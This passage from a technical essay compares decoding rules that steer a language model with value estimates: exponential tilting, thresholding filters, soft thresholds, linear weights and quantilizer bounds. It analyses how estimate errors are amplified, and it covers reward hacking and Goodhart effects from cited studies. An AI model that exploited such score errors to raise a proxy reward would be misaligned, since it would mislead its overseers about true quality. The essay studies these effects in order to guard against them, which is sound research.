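- limit the change in its probabilities in proportion to the change in scores, as measured by KL divergence or the wider family of Rényi divergences.

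Such a rule has to give an option some probability under one set of scores and none under another, so the divergence between those two distributions is infinite. The same reasoning applies to the value filter. The tilt avoids this because it never reduces a probability to zero.

A rule can exclude options and still be smooth if change is measured by the difference in probabilities, as with TV. Epasto and colleagues construct such a rule, the piecewise linear soft-max. It gives zero probability to options that score more than a fixed margin below the best, and an option's probability falls gradually to zero as its score approaches that cut-off. A smaller margin makes the rule more sensitive to errors. Unlike the filter's threshold, which is an absolute value, this cut-off is relative to the best option.

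Softening the filter's threshold also removes the jump. One of the baselines in the experiments of Einbinder and colleagues, CARDS, draws candidate tokens from the base policy and accepts each one with probability

min{1, exp((V̂(a) − τ)/β)}

where τ is a threshold that rises over the course of the response and β is set to 0.1. Tokens above the threshold keep their relative probabilities, as they do under the filter. Below it, the chance of acceptance falls exponentially, at the same rate as a tilt with λ = 10. A token 0.05 below the threshold still has a 61% chance of acceptance.

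Applying this rule to the four-token example with τ = 0.5 gives the following worst cases:

| Rule | Original values, η = 0.15 | B at 0.52, η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.429 |
| Tilt, λ = 10 (exact) | 0.583 | 0.016 |
| Soft threshold, β = 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |

The soft threshold avoids both large failures, but even with exact values it gives C and D a combined probability of 9.7% in the original example, whereas the filter excludes them.

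### The exponential mechanism

Researchers in differential privacy use the tilt's formula because it is stable. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a calculation's output. If two data sets differ in one person's entry, the probability of any result can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the protection.

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) applied this idea to auctions. A seller with unlimited copies of a digital product wants the price that brings in the most revenue, given the buyers' bids. A single bidder can change the best price dramatically, and a slightly different price can reduce revenue from the maximum to zero. For example, if every buyer will pay up to $1, nothing sells at $1.01.

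Their solution, the exponential mechanism, chooses the price at random. In lecture slides on the paper, Avigad (2008) gives the probability of a result as proportional to exp(εq) times a base measure, where q is the result's quality score. The base measure corresponds to the base policy in decoding, ε to λ, and q to the value estimate.

The privacy proof is almost the same as the proof of the odds limit. If one person can change a score by at most Δ, the numerator and denominator of each probability each change by a factor of at most e^(εΔ), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2εΔ). Replacing Δ with η and ε with λ gives e^(2λη).

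The guarantee is useful only if the exponent is small. Privacy researchers keep it small by dividing the strength by the sensitivity of the score. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) analyses a version that multiplies the score by ε/(2Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. With ε = 1 and Δ = 0.15, the multiplier would be 3.3. Decoders don't automatically tie the tilt strength to the size of the errors. At λ = 10 and η = 0.15, the exponent 2λη is 3, so one token's probability could change by a factor of up to 20.

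Rogers and Steinke also show that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most one eighth of the square of that exponent. For the tilt, the divergence between the exact and mistaken policies is therefore at most λ²η²/2 nats. With η = 0.15, this bound is 0.011 nats at λ = 1 and 1.125 nats at λ = 10. The filter has no such bound, because one wrongly removed token makes the divergence infinite.

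Statisticians use exponential weights for a similar reason. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) studies selecting the largest of several estimated means. If the true means are tied, a tiny change in the data can change the selection, and the usual normal approximation for the result fails. Replacing the hard selection with exponential weights makes the result change smoothly with the data, but the theorem does not specify how small λ must be for this to work. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) derives a stability guarantee for softmax selection that weakens as λ grows.

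These results support the tilt at small strengths, but they do not show that it is more stable than a value filter. In both the auction and the problem of selecting a mean, the unstable alternative is picking the single best option, which the tilt itself approaches as λ grows. A filter with a fixed threshold has different weaknesses.

### Shifts, rescaling and other distortions

The worst-case limits depend on the size of the errors, but the pattern of the errors across candidates matters just as much. If the estimator adds the same amount to every candidate's value, the shift cancels and the tilted probabilities do not change. Epasto and colleagues call this translation invariance.

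The tilt therefore depends only on the spread R of the errors, the largest d(a) minus the smallest. Rogers and Steinke make the same observation about the exponential mechanism. The odds change by a factor of at most e^(λR), and the bound on the TV becomes tanh(λR/4). This bound also follows from a general theorem in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023), which limits the TV between any two distributions according to how much their probability ratios vary. When the errors range from −η to η, R is 2η and the bound is tanh(λη/2) again.

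An error that shifts every candidate's estimated value by the same amount can make the filter reject every token or none. With a threshold of 0.5, if every candidate has a true value between 0.5 and 0.6, an estimator that is 0.1 too low puts them all below the threshold, and the filter has to use its fallback. If every true value is between 0.4 and 0.5, an estimator that is 0.1 too high lets them all through, and the filter does nothing.

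The cancellation requires a fixed tilt strength, but in the constrained tilt, a shift changes the strength. If every estimate in the four-token example is 0.05 too low and c is 0.8, the rule increases λ_t from 3.04 to about 5.76 to bring the average estimate up to c, which moves the next-token distribution by 0.14 in TV.

If the estimator multiplies every value by a constant k, the tilt acts as if its strength were kλ. An estimator that squeezes its predictions towards the middle therefore weakens the tilt, and one that exaggerates differences strengthens it. A developer who chooses λ by trial and error can compensate for a consistent rescaling without noticing it. The filter is unaffected if no prediction crosses the threshold c, as when c is 0.5 and every prediction moves halfway towards 0.5.

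The FUDGE rule multiplies the base probability by the estimate, so, unlike with exponential tilting, rescaling every estimate by the same factor has no effect, but shifting them all by a constant does. Removing the exponential is not enough to make a rule robust, because FUDGE can amplify errors more than an exponential does when values are low. If a token's true value is 0.02 and its estimate is 0.05, the error multiplies the token's weight by 2.5 under FUDGE, but by only 1.35 under the tilt at λ = 10.

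The filter ignores any distortion that keeps each token on its own side of the threshold, even one that scrambles the order of the tokens on that side. It needs only a correct yes or no for each token. The tilt needs accurate differences between tokens. The table applies four distortions to the original example and gives the resulting TV for each rule:

| Distortion | Estimates for A, B, C, D | Filter, c = 0.5 | Tilt, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 10 |
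|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate 0.1 too high | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Only C 0.1 too high | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Estimates squeezed halfway to 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.148 |
| Order scrambled on each side of c | 0.55, 0.95, 0.05, 0.45 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.884 |

Overestimating C by 0.1 changes the filter's output by 0.222 but has little effect on the strong tilt, because C is still far behind A. In the last row, where the errors are as large as 0.35, the filter still accepts exactly A and B, while the strong tilt moves almost all its probability from A to B.

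Errors of 0.15 are realistic for a learned estimator. Einbinder and colleagues grouped their estimator's predictions by size and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual rates of safe responses. This average, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.127 to 0.204 across three datasets and four stages of the response. The largest error among the candidates at a given step could be higher than this average.

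However, calibration error does not show whether the candidates at a step share the same error. If they do, the fixed-strength tilt gives the same probabilities however large the error is. To find out how much errors would change those probabilities, Einbinder and colleagues would need to measure errors in the value differences between candidates for the same next token. For the filter, they would need to measure how often an error puts a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold.

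## Why does a stronger tilt favour overestimated tokens?

The worst-case limits assume that an adversary chooses the errors. If the errors are instead random and average zero, the tilt still favours overestimated tokens, because an overestimate adds more to a token's weight than an equal underestimate removes. At λ = 10, an estimate that is 0.2 too high multiplies the weight by 7.4, and one that is 0.2 too low multiplies it by 0.14. These factors average 3.8, whereas an error of zero would multiply the weight by 1.

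### The average weight under random noise

Let V̂(a) = V(a) + d, where the error d follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the bell curve for d by exp(λd) gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on λσ² and scaled by exp(λ²σ²/2). The average weight is therefore

average of exp(λV̂) = exp(λV) · exp(λ²σ²/2) = exp(λ(V + λσ²/2))

On average, noise acts like an increase of λσ²/2 in the token's value. The table gives the factor exp(λ²σ²/2):

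| Tilt strength | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.001 | 1.005 | 1.02 |
| λ = 3 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| λ = 10 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 7.39 |

Suppose two tokens have the same true value, but the errors in their estimates are normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. At λ = 10, the tilt gives the noisier token 6.5 times as much weight on average. If every token is equally noisy, the noise raises all their average weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised.

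Noise affects which tokens the tilt picks even when every token's value estimate is equally noisy. With many candidates, the errors of the chosen tokens follow the shifted bell curve, so the average overestimate is λσ². For σ = 0.2, that is 0.04 at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 10. However strong the tilt, the overestimate cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, which averages about 2.2σ, or 0.43 here, for 40 equally likely tokens of equal value.

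A token's average weight can be a poor guide to its average probability, which also depends on the other tokens' weights. If there are only two tokens, with equal values and equal base probabilities, each is equally likely to have the higher estimate, so each has an average probability of 0.5, however noisy one of the estimates is. If there are instead thousands of tokens at each noise level, and each group has half the base probability, the errors average out within each group and the noisier group gets 87% of the probability. A single noisy token falls between these cases. Suppose its base probability is 0.1, σ is 0.2, and the other tokens have the same value and exact estimates. At λ = 10, its average probability is then about 0.2, double its base probability, although noise multiplies its average weight by about seven.

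The formula also doesn't account for the estimate having to lie between 0 and 1. A token with a value of 0.9 can be overestimated by at most 0.1. If the estimates are cut off at 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.2 at λ = 10 multiplies the average weight by 1.3 for a token with a value of 0.9, by 6.0 for a value of 0.5 and by 7.4 for a value of 0.1. The same noise therefore raises the average weight of unsafe tokens by a larger factor than that of safe ones.

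This matters little when the tilt is weak. Einbinder and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their estimates and ran the tilt at λ = 0.2, where even noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies the average weight by only 1.02.

### The filter's own selection effect

The filter also favours overestimated tokens. At c = 0.5, a token with a true value of 0.1 and σ = 0.2 passes only if its value is overestimated by at least 0.4, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. But once a token passes, the filter gives it no extra weight for a higher estimate.

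In the four-token example, suppose that only D's estimate is noisy, with σ = 0.2. D's average probability is then:

| Rule | Exact estimate | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.28% |
| Tilt, λ = 3.61 | 0.95% | 1.2% |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | 0.008% | 0.056% |

Noise makes D about seven times as likely under the strong tilt, but D is still rarer than under the filter because A scores much higher. The tilt at λ = 3.61, which matches the filter's average value, picks D more often than the filter does, but noise is not the main reason, since this tilt would also do so with exact estimates.

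The filter can favour tokens with noisy value estimates more than the tilt does. Among tokens with a true value of 0.4, just below the threshold, those with σ = 0.05 pass 2.3% of the time and those with σ = 0.2 pass 31% of the time, a ratio of almost 14. For the tilt at λ = 10, the ratio of average weights is 6.5. The tilt also favours noisy tokens above the threshold, but there the filter favours well-estimated ones. At a true value of 0.6, 98% of the well-estimated tokens pass and only 69% of the noisy ones.

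### Heavy-tailed errors

Large Gaussian errors are so rare that the average of exp(λd) is finite at any strength. For some other distributions it is infinite. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(tx) · P(d > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

The average weight is then infinite at every positive λ.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how such errors affect a language model trained on a learned reward with a KL penalty. The ideal result of that training is an exponential tilt over whole responses. The paper models the score as the true reward plus an error, and proves that if the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence.

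The proof moves a total probability of about 1/t onto responses that score above t. This raises the average score by at least about 1 and the KL divergence from the original distribution by roughly (1/t) · ln((1/t)/P(score > t)) nats. If P(score > t) is 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and keeps shrinking as t grows. If P(score > t) is e^(−t), the divergence stays near 1 nat. When the extreme scores come from errors, the average score rises but the true reward barely changes.

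If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

A hard threshold does not protect against overestimation. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that samples from the base model and keeps only responses that score above a threshold t. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true reward's, the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to that of the base model as t rises, since almost all responses that pass a very high threshold do so because of an extreme error.

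A value estimate between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the effect. The effect could matter for decoders that put an unbounded reward score in the exponent. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly Gaussian, and the one ambiguous case was also consistent with a light tail. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

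Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good outcome if the error depends on the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have exact scores. The scores are right on average at every level of true reward. But a very high threshold accepts almost only responses from the noisy middle group, whose true rewards are at most 1, even though better responses exist. This unequal-noise problem affects both thresholding and exponential tilting.

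*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results suggesting that selecting for a high score remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, selection becomes useless and then harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too strongly must lower the true reward.

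*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Because ordinary reward scores appeared light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising each score's absolute value to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the training score generally kept rising.

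The collapse did not occur when Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily, replaced KL. The judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. However, the penalty coefficient stayed the same, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. Raising scores to a power preserves their order, so a filter would accept the same responses if its threshold were raised to the same power.

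### A bound for any weight

The tilt and the filter both give each token a weight w(V̂), so a single inequality covers both. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the base policy, √E[(V̂ − V)²], and let E denote an average over the base policy. The average error of the chosen tokens is E[w · (V̂ − V)]/E[w]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

ε · √E[w²] / E[w]

This limits the gap between the steered policy's average estimated value and its average true value. A developer can calculate the factor √E[w²]/E[w] without knowing the true values. It equals 1 for the base policy and rises as the rule concentrates probability on fewer tokens. For the filter it is 1/√Z_c.

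The factors for the four-token example, with estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, are:

| Rule | Average estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 0.721 | 1.03 |
| Weight equal to V̂ (FUDGE) | 0.764 | 1.08 |
| Tilt, λ = 3.61 | 0.814 | 1.18 |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0.814 | 1.20 |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | 0.880 | 1.44 |
| Always pick A | 0.900 | 1.58 |

By this measure, the exponential is no more sensitive to value errors than the filter when both reach the same average. Its factor is larger at λ = 10 because it steers harder there. A filter's factor can also be much larger, reaching 10 when the filter accepts only 1% of the base probability.

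The factor matters because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare token is large. Suppose one token has a base probability of 0.0001, a true value of 0 and an estimate of 1, while every other token has a value of 0.5 and an exact estimate. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The tilt picks the bad token 1.5% of the time at λ = 10 and 69% of the time at λ = 20. The filter is harmless at c = 0.5, where every token passes, but at c = 0.6 it accepts only the bad token. The bound on the overestimate is almost exact for the tilt at λ = 20, where it is 0.69, and for the filter at c = 0.6, where it is 1.

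### Linear weights

For a given average estimate, the weight with the smallest factor is neither exponential nor all-or-nothing. The square of the factor equals 1 plus the χ² divergence, E[(q/π − 1)²], another measure of how far a policy q has moved from π. Minimising the factor therefore means replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this for complete responses. They choose q to maximise the average score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence. The derivative of a square is linear, so the solution is linear in the score r̂:

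q(y) = π(y) · max{0, (r̂(y) − ν)/β}

The cut-off ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller β gives stronger steering.

This rule removes low-scoring tokens, as the filter does, and favours high scores among the rest, as the tilt does. For the four tokens with β = 0.364, the cut-off is 0.317 and the probabilities are 0.640, 0.315, 0.045 and 0. The average estimate is 0.814 and the factor is 1.17, slightly below 1.18 for the matching tilt and 1.20 for the filter. If D's estimate has noise with σ = 0.2, D's average probability is 0.35%.

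Well above the cut-off, noise doesn't change an option's average weight, because an overestimate adds as much weight as an equal underestimate removes. As an option's score crosses the cut-off, its weight changes gradually instead of jumping as it does with the filter.

Huang and colleagues call their method inference-time pessimism because it avoids relying on high scores for responses that the base model rarely produces. It draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate the cut-off, and accepts each response with probability proportional to its weight.

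They compare pessimism with best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Their guarantee depends on coverage, C, the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the responses of a better policy π* that the developer wants to match. Pessimism with a suitable β falls short of π* by at most a constant times ε√C, and no method that relies on the same samples and scores can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-N gets worse once N is too large, because more samples are more likely to include a badly overestimated response. Even with the best N, its shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for pessimism, ignoring constants.

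Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that exponential weights can fail to meet the guarantee at any strength. Sampling from exponential weights can also require many responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number needed can grow like e^λ, which is about 22,000 at λ = 10, whereas for linear weights it grows roughly in proportion to 1/β.

Their experiments used up to 8,192 responses per question on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy with the smallest and largest of four reward models:

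| Test | Reward model | Pessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (smallest) | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GSM8K | ARMO (largest) | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| MATH | OASST (smallest) | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| MATH | ARMO (largest) | +91.4 | +102.1 |
| MMLU | OASST (smallest) | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| MMLU | ARMO (largest) | +24.6 | +22.2 |

Pessimism prevented the losses from the weak reward model but gave up some of the gains from the strong one on GSM8K and MATH. Many of the differences across the experiments were not statistically significant, including those on MMLU in this comparison. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N used a fixed, large N. Best-of-N corresponds to an extremely strong tilt, so the results give little evidence about exponential weights at moderate strengths.

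### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the better weight depends on the prompt. They define a family of weights that runs from exponential to linear. With λ as the tilt strength, the weight of a response is

w = [1 + (α − 1) · λr̂]^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1 this becomes exp(λr̂), and at α = 2 it is 1 + λr̂. At λ = 10, the odds of a response scoring 0.9 against one scoring 0.5 rise by a factor of 55 under the exponential, 2.5 at α = 1.5 and 1.7 at α = 2. Unlike Huang and colleagues' rule, the linear version (α = 2) has no cut-off, so its factor for this pair cannot exceed 1.8, however large λ is.

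Their method chooses α from the shape of the scores near the maximum. They scale scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). A large κ means that many responses score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail. With κ = 4, 56% of responses score above 0.9, while with κ = 1/4 only 0.01% do. Kwa and colleagues instead use "heavy-tailed" to describe an unbounded error that is occasionally enormous.

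Hsu and colleagues compare the weights using a bound that adds the root-mean-square term above to the error from drawing finitely many samples, then subtracts the gain in average score. They conclude that linear weights are better when κ is large, because the exponential's root-mean-square factor grows too fast. They argue that when κ is small, good responses are so rare that only exponential weights favour them strongly enough.

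The argument relies on approximations that break down under strong steering. For κ = 4 and λ = 10, their approximation puts the exponential's root-mean-square factor at 7.25, but exact calculation gives 1.28. Most responses already score near the maximum, so favouring them changes little. The table uses exact values at λ = 10 and ignores the sampling error:

| Scores | Factor, exponential | Factor, linear | Gain, exponential | Gain, linear | Exponential has the better bound if |
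|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many near the maximum, κ = 4 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.175 | 0.079 | ε < 0.40 |
| Few near the maximum, κ = 1/4 | 5.16 | 1.14 | 0.408 | 0.089 | ε < 0.08 |

At this strength, the advice reverses. Exponential weights tolerate large errors when high scores are common, but only small errors when high scores are rare, where sampling error would also count against them. At λ = 1, the exponential has the better bound in both cases, whatever the error. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they do not settle which weight performs better in practice.

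The reversed advice fits earlier theory, described in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), that attributes the harm to high-scoring outputs the base model rarely produces. That paper keeps the exponential tilt but first corrects the score with a limited number of true labels.

Hsu and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended prompts. They used four reward models and between 1 and 1,024 responses per prompt, and averaged the results over ten trials. They estimated κ from the top √N scores for each prompt and set α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so a prompt with the median estimate gets an α of 1.5.

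With best-of-N and exponential weights, the true reward typically rose and then fell as N grew. With linear weights it levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher peaks than linear weights and avoided the later fall. It beat every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and one reward model, but only matched best-of-N or linear weights in some other combinations. Hsu and colleagues show these results only as curves, without tables of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. An intermediate weight could also do well because it steers moderately, even if κ is a poor guide to the right α.

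Huang and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both reweight whole responses, not tokens. The root-mean-square bound also holds for a single token choice, but their guarantees and experiments do not cover a decoder that applies a linear weight hundreds of times in a row. A linear weight for tokens has a separate justification, because when the reward is 0 or 1, the exact token weight for the whole-response optimum is linear in V.

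## Which rule picks truly better tokens when the estimate is wrong?

The average true value of the tokens each rule picks is a more direct test than total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities change but not whether the change leads to worse tokens.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, under one pattern of errors and a further condition, the filter picks better tokens on average than the constrained tilt. However, they compare the two rules at the same threshold, where the filter steers the model more strongly and does better even when the estimates are exact. At equal KL divergence, the tilt does better when the estimates are exact, and in the example below the filter does better only when the errors are large and adversarial.

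### The guarantee

The result, Proposition 3.8, concerns the version of the tilt that adjusts its strength at each step until the average estimate equals c. The base policy's average value must be below c, since otherwise this tilt changes nothing. Every error has the same size η and pushes the estimate towards the threshold, or across it:

V̂(a) = V(a) − η if V(a) > c, and V(a) + η if V(a) < c

The average estimate under the base policy must also stay below c. Two probabilities then describe how the rules behave with the mistaken estimates:

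- M_t is the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c.
- P_t is the probability that the tilt picks a token whose true value is above c.

The proposition states that

average true value under the filter − average true value under the tilt ≥ 2η(1 − M_t − P_t)

The filter therefore does better whenever M_t + P_t < 1. Since 1 − P_t is the tilt's chance of picking a token below the threshold, this condition means the filter picks such tokens less often than the tilt does.

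The proof compares the average true value of each rule's picks. Every token the filter accepts has an estimate of at least c, so the estimates of its picks average at least c. The true value is η higher than the estimate for picks that are truly above c, and η lower for the rest, so the filter's average true value is at least c + η(1 − 2M_t). The tilt's strength is set so that the estimates of its picks average exactly c, and the same correction gives an average true value of c + η(2P_t − 1). Subtracting the tilt's average from the filter's gives the bound.

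In the four-token example at c = 0.8, either rule can do better. With η = 0.05, the estimates are 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. The filter still accepts only A and averages 0.9, while the tilt picks A 66% of the time and averages 0.816. With η = 0.15, A's estimate falls to 0.75 and B's rises to 0.85. The filter now accepts only B and averages 0.7, while the tilt still picks A 37% of the time and averages 0.760. In this second case M_t + P_t is 1.37, and the proposition gives no guarantee.

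### The simulations

Einbinder and colleagues checked the bound on a vocabulary of 50 tokens with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. They used five base policies: one uniform, two that favour low values, one with clusters around 0.2 and 0.8, and one concentrated around 0.4. The threshold was 0.65 for the uniform policy and 0.55 for the others. They applied the adversarial pattern above and, separately, random errors between −η and η, for which they averaged the results over 400 draws.

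The table gives the filter's lead in average true value. The column for exact estimates is calculated directly from their set-up. The other columns are their results.

| Base policy | Exact estimates | Adversarial, η = 0.05 | Adversarial, η = 0.20 | Random, η = 0.05 | Random, η = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.111 | 0.180 | 0.178 |
| Mildly favours low values | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
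| Strongly favours low values | 0.172 | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Two clusters | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.190 | 0.244 | 0.252 |
| Concentrated around 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.043 (η = 0.10) | 0.066 | 0.065 (η = 0.10) |

The filter led in every run. In the adversarial runs, its lead was 2 to 13 times the proven bound, except for the concentrated policy at η = 0.10. There, M_t + P_t was 1.019 and the bound was negative, but the filter still led by 0.043. For the policy with two clusters, the lead stayed positive up to an adversarial error of about 0.32.

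The filter's lead over the tilt is smallest for the concentrated policy because so much of its probability lies near the threshold. At η = 0.10, 86% of the filter's picks have true values below 0.55. The average true value is 0.524 for the filter's picks and 0.482 for the tilt's.

### The same threshold is not the same amount of steering

The filter leads because it requires every token to reach c, while the tilt requires only the average to do so. The first column of results shows that the lead does not come from resisting errors. In the uniform case with exact estimates, the filter accepts the 18 tokens with values above 0.65, which average 0.827, while the tilt is only strong enough to bring its average to 0.650.

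Adversarial errors reduce the filter's lead. At η = 0.20, the filter's average falls by 0.098, to 0.729, while the tilt's falls by 0.032, to 0.618. The filter is more sensitive by this measure, but it stays ahead because it started 0.177 higher.

The tilt loses so little partly because it can adjust its strength. The errors lower the estimates of the good tokens, so the rule raises λ_t from 1.83 to 3.74 to bring the average estimate back to 0.65. If λ_t stayed at 1.83, the tilt's average would fall by 0.084, to 0.566. Decoders that use one strength everywhere lack this correction.

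Random errors hardly change the comparison. In the uniform case, errors of up to 0.20 lower each rule's average by less than 0.02.

Once the condition holds, the bound on the gap grows linearly with η as long as M_t and P_t stay the same, but the filter's actual lead usually shrinks as adversarial errors grow. Einbinder and colleagues describe the gap itself as growing linearly. The bound is zero when η is zero, although the filter already leads by 0.177 there, because the proof uses only the fact that the filter's estimates average at least c, not how far above c they are.

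The filter achieves its higher average by moving further from the base policy. In the uniform case with exact values, its KL divergence is 1.02 nats, compared with 0.13 for the tilt. In the concentrated case, the figures are 1.98 and 0.68. Comparing the rules at the same threshold therefore does not separate how strongly each one steers from how well it handles errors.

### Comparing the rules at equal KL divergence

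Mudgal and colleagues compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the base model, and prefer the method that gains more reward for the same divergence. To compare the filter and the tilt in a similar way, we would choose λ so that both rules have the same divergence, use value estimates of the same quality for both, and then measure the true value of the tokens each rule selects.

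When the value estimates are exact, exponential tilting does better than thresholding, because no other policy reaches as high an average value at the same KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove the same result for whole responses in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. The open question is how large the errors must be before thresholding does better.

The table shows which rule picks truly better tokens in the uniform case under the adversarial pattern from Proposition 3.8. The last column uses λ values of about 7.4, 9.0 and 15.1 in the three rows, so that the tilt has the same KL divergence as the filter in each row.

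| Error η | Filter, c = 0.65 | Tilt, same threshold | Tilt, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.658 | 0.881 |
| 0.20 | 0.729 | 0.618 | 0.716 |

At equal divergence, the tilt picks better tokens when the estimates are exact or the errors are small, and the filter does slightly better at η = 0.20. The filter's average rises a little at η = 0.05 because the errors remove three tokens just above the threshold, which were the lowest-valued ones it had kept, and add only two from below.

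A harder test keeps λ at 7.4 but replaces this error pattern with the worst case for each rule, the errors that lower its own average most. At η = 0.05, the filter averages 0.806 and the tilt averages 0.835. The order reverses at an error between 0.10 and 0.15, and at η = 0.20 the filter averages 0.720 and the tilt averages 0.675. Errors of that size lower the tilt's average by 0.200 and the filter's by 0.107, so the claim that exponentiation amplifies errors holds at this λ.

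The filter beats the tilt here only when the errors are both large and adversarial. With random errors of up to 0.20 and the same λ, the tilt averages about 0.85 and the filter about 0.81. These figures describe one base policy and one threshold, and they would change if more probability lay near the threshold or if the top tokens were nearly tied.

### A limit that holds for any errors

Unlike the comparisons so far, another argument for thresholding does not depend on assumptions about the errors. It comes from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best-scoring tenth.

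The value filter does the same thing, with the accepted mass Z_c in place of q, so no token becomes more than 1/Z_c times as likely as before. For any cost C(a) that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the filter ≤ (1/Z_c) · average cost under the base policy

This holds even if the estimator ignores the cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) likewise reports that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution.

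Suppose the base policy's next token leads to a privacy leak one time in a thousand, and the estimator was trained only to detect violence. If 70% of the base probability passes the filter, the leak rate can rise to at most 1.43 per thousand. The same bound applies to the chance of an unsafe ending, 1 − V(a), which is 0.34 for the base policy in the four-token example. Any filter that accepts 70% of the probability can raise this chance to at most 0.34/0.7 = 0.486, however bad its estimates are. With exact estimates, the chance falls to 0.186.

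A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee against rare harms. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the square root of the KL divergence limits how much a policy can improve the expected true reward. For values between 0 and 1, the average can rise or fall by at most √(KL/2). The filter's KL divergence of 0.357 nats gives a limit of 0.42, which is too loose to be much use in bounding a harm that occurs one time in a thousand.

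The heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues depends on this weakness. It makes some extremely rare responses a million times as likely, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A rule that never makes a response more than ten times as likely would prevent this.

### The tilt's limit

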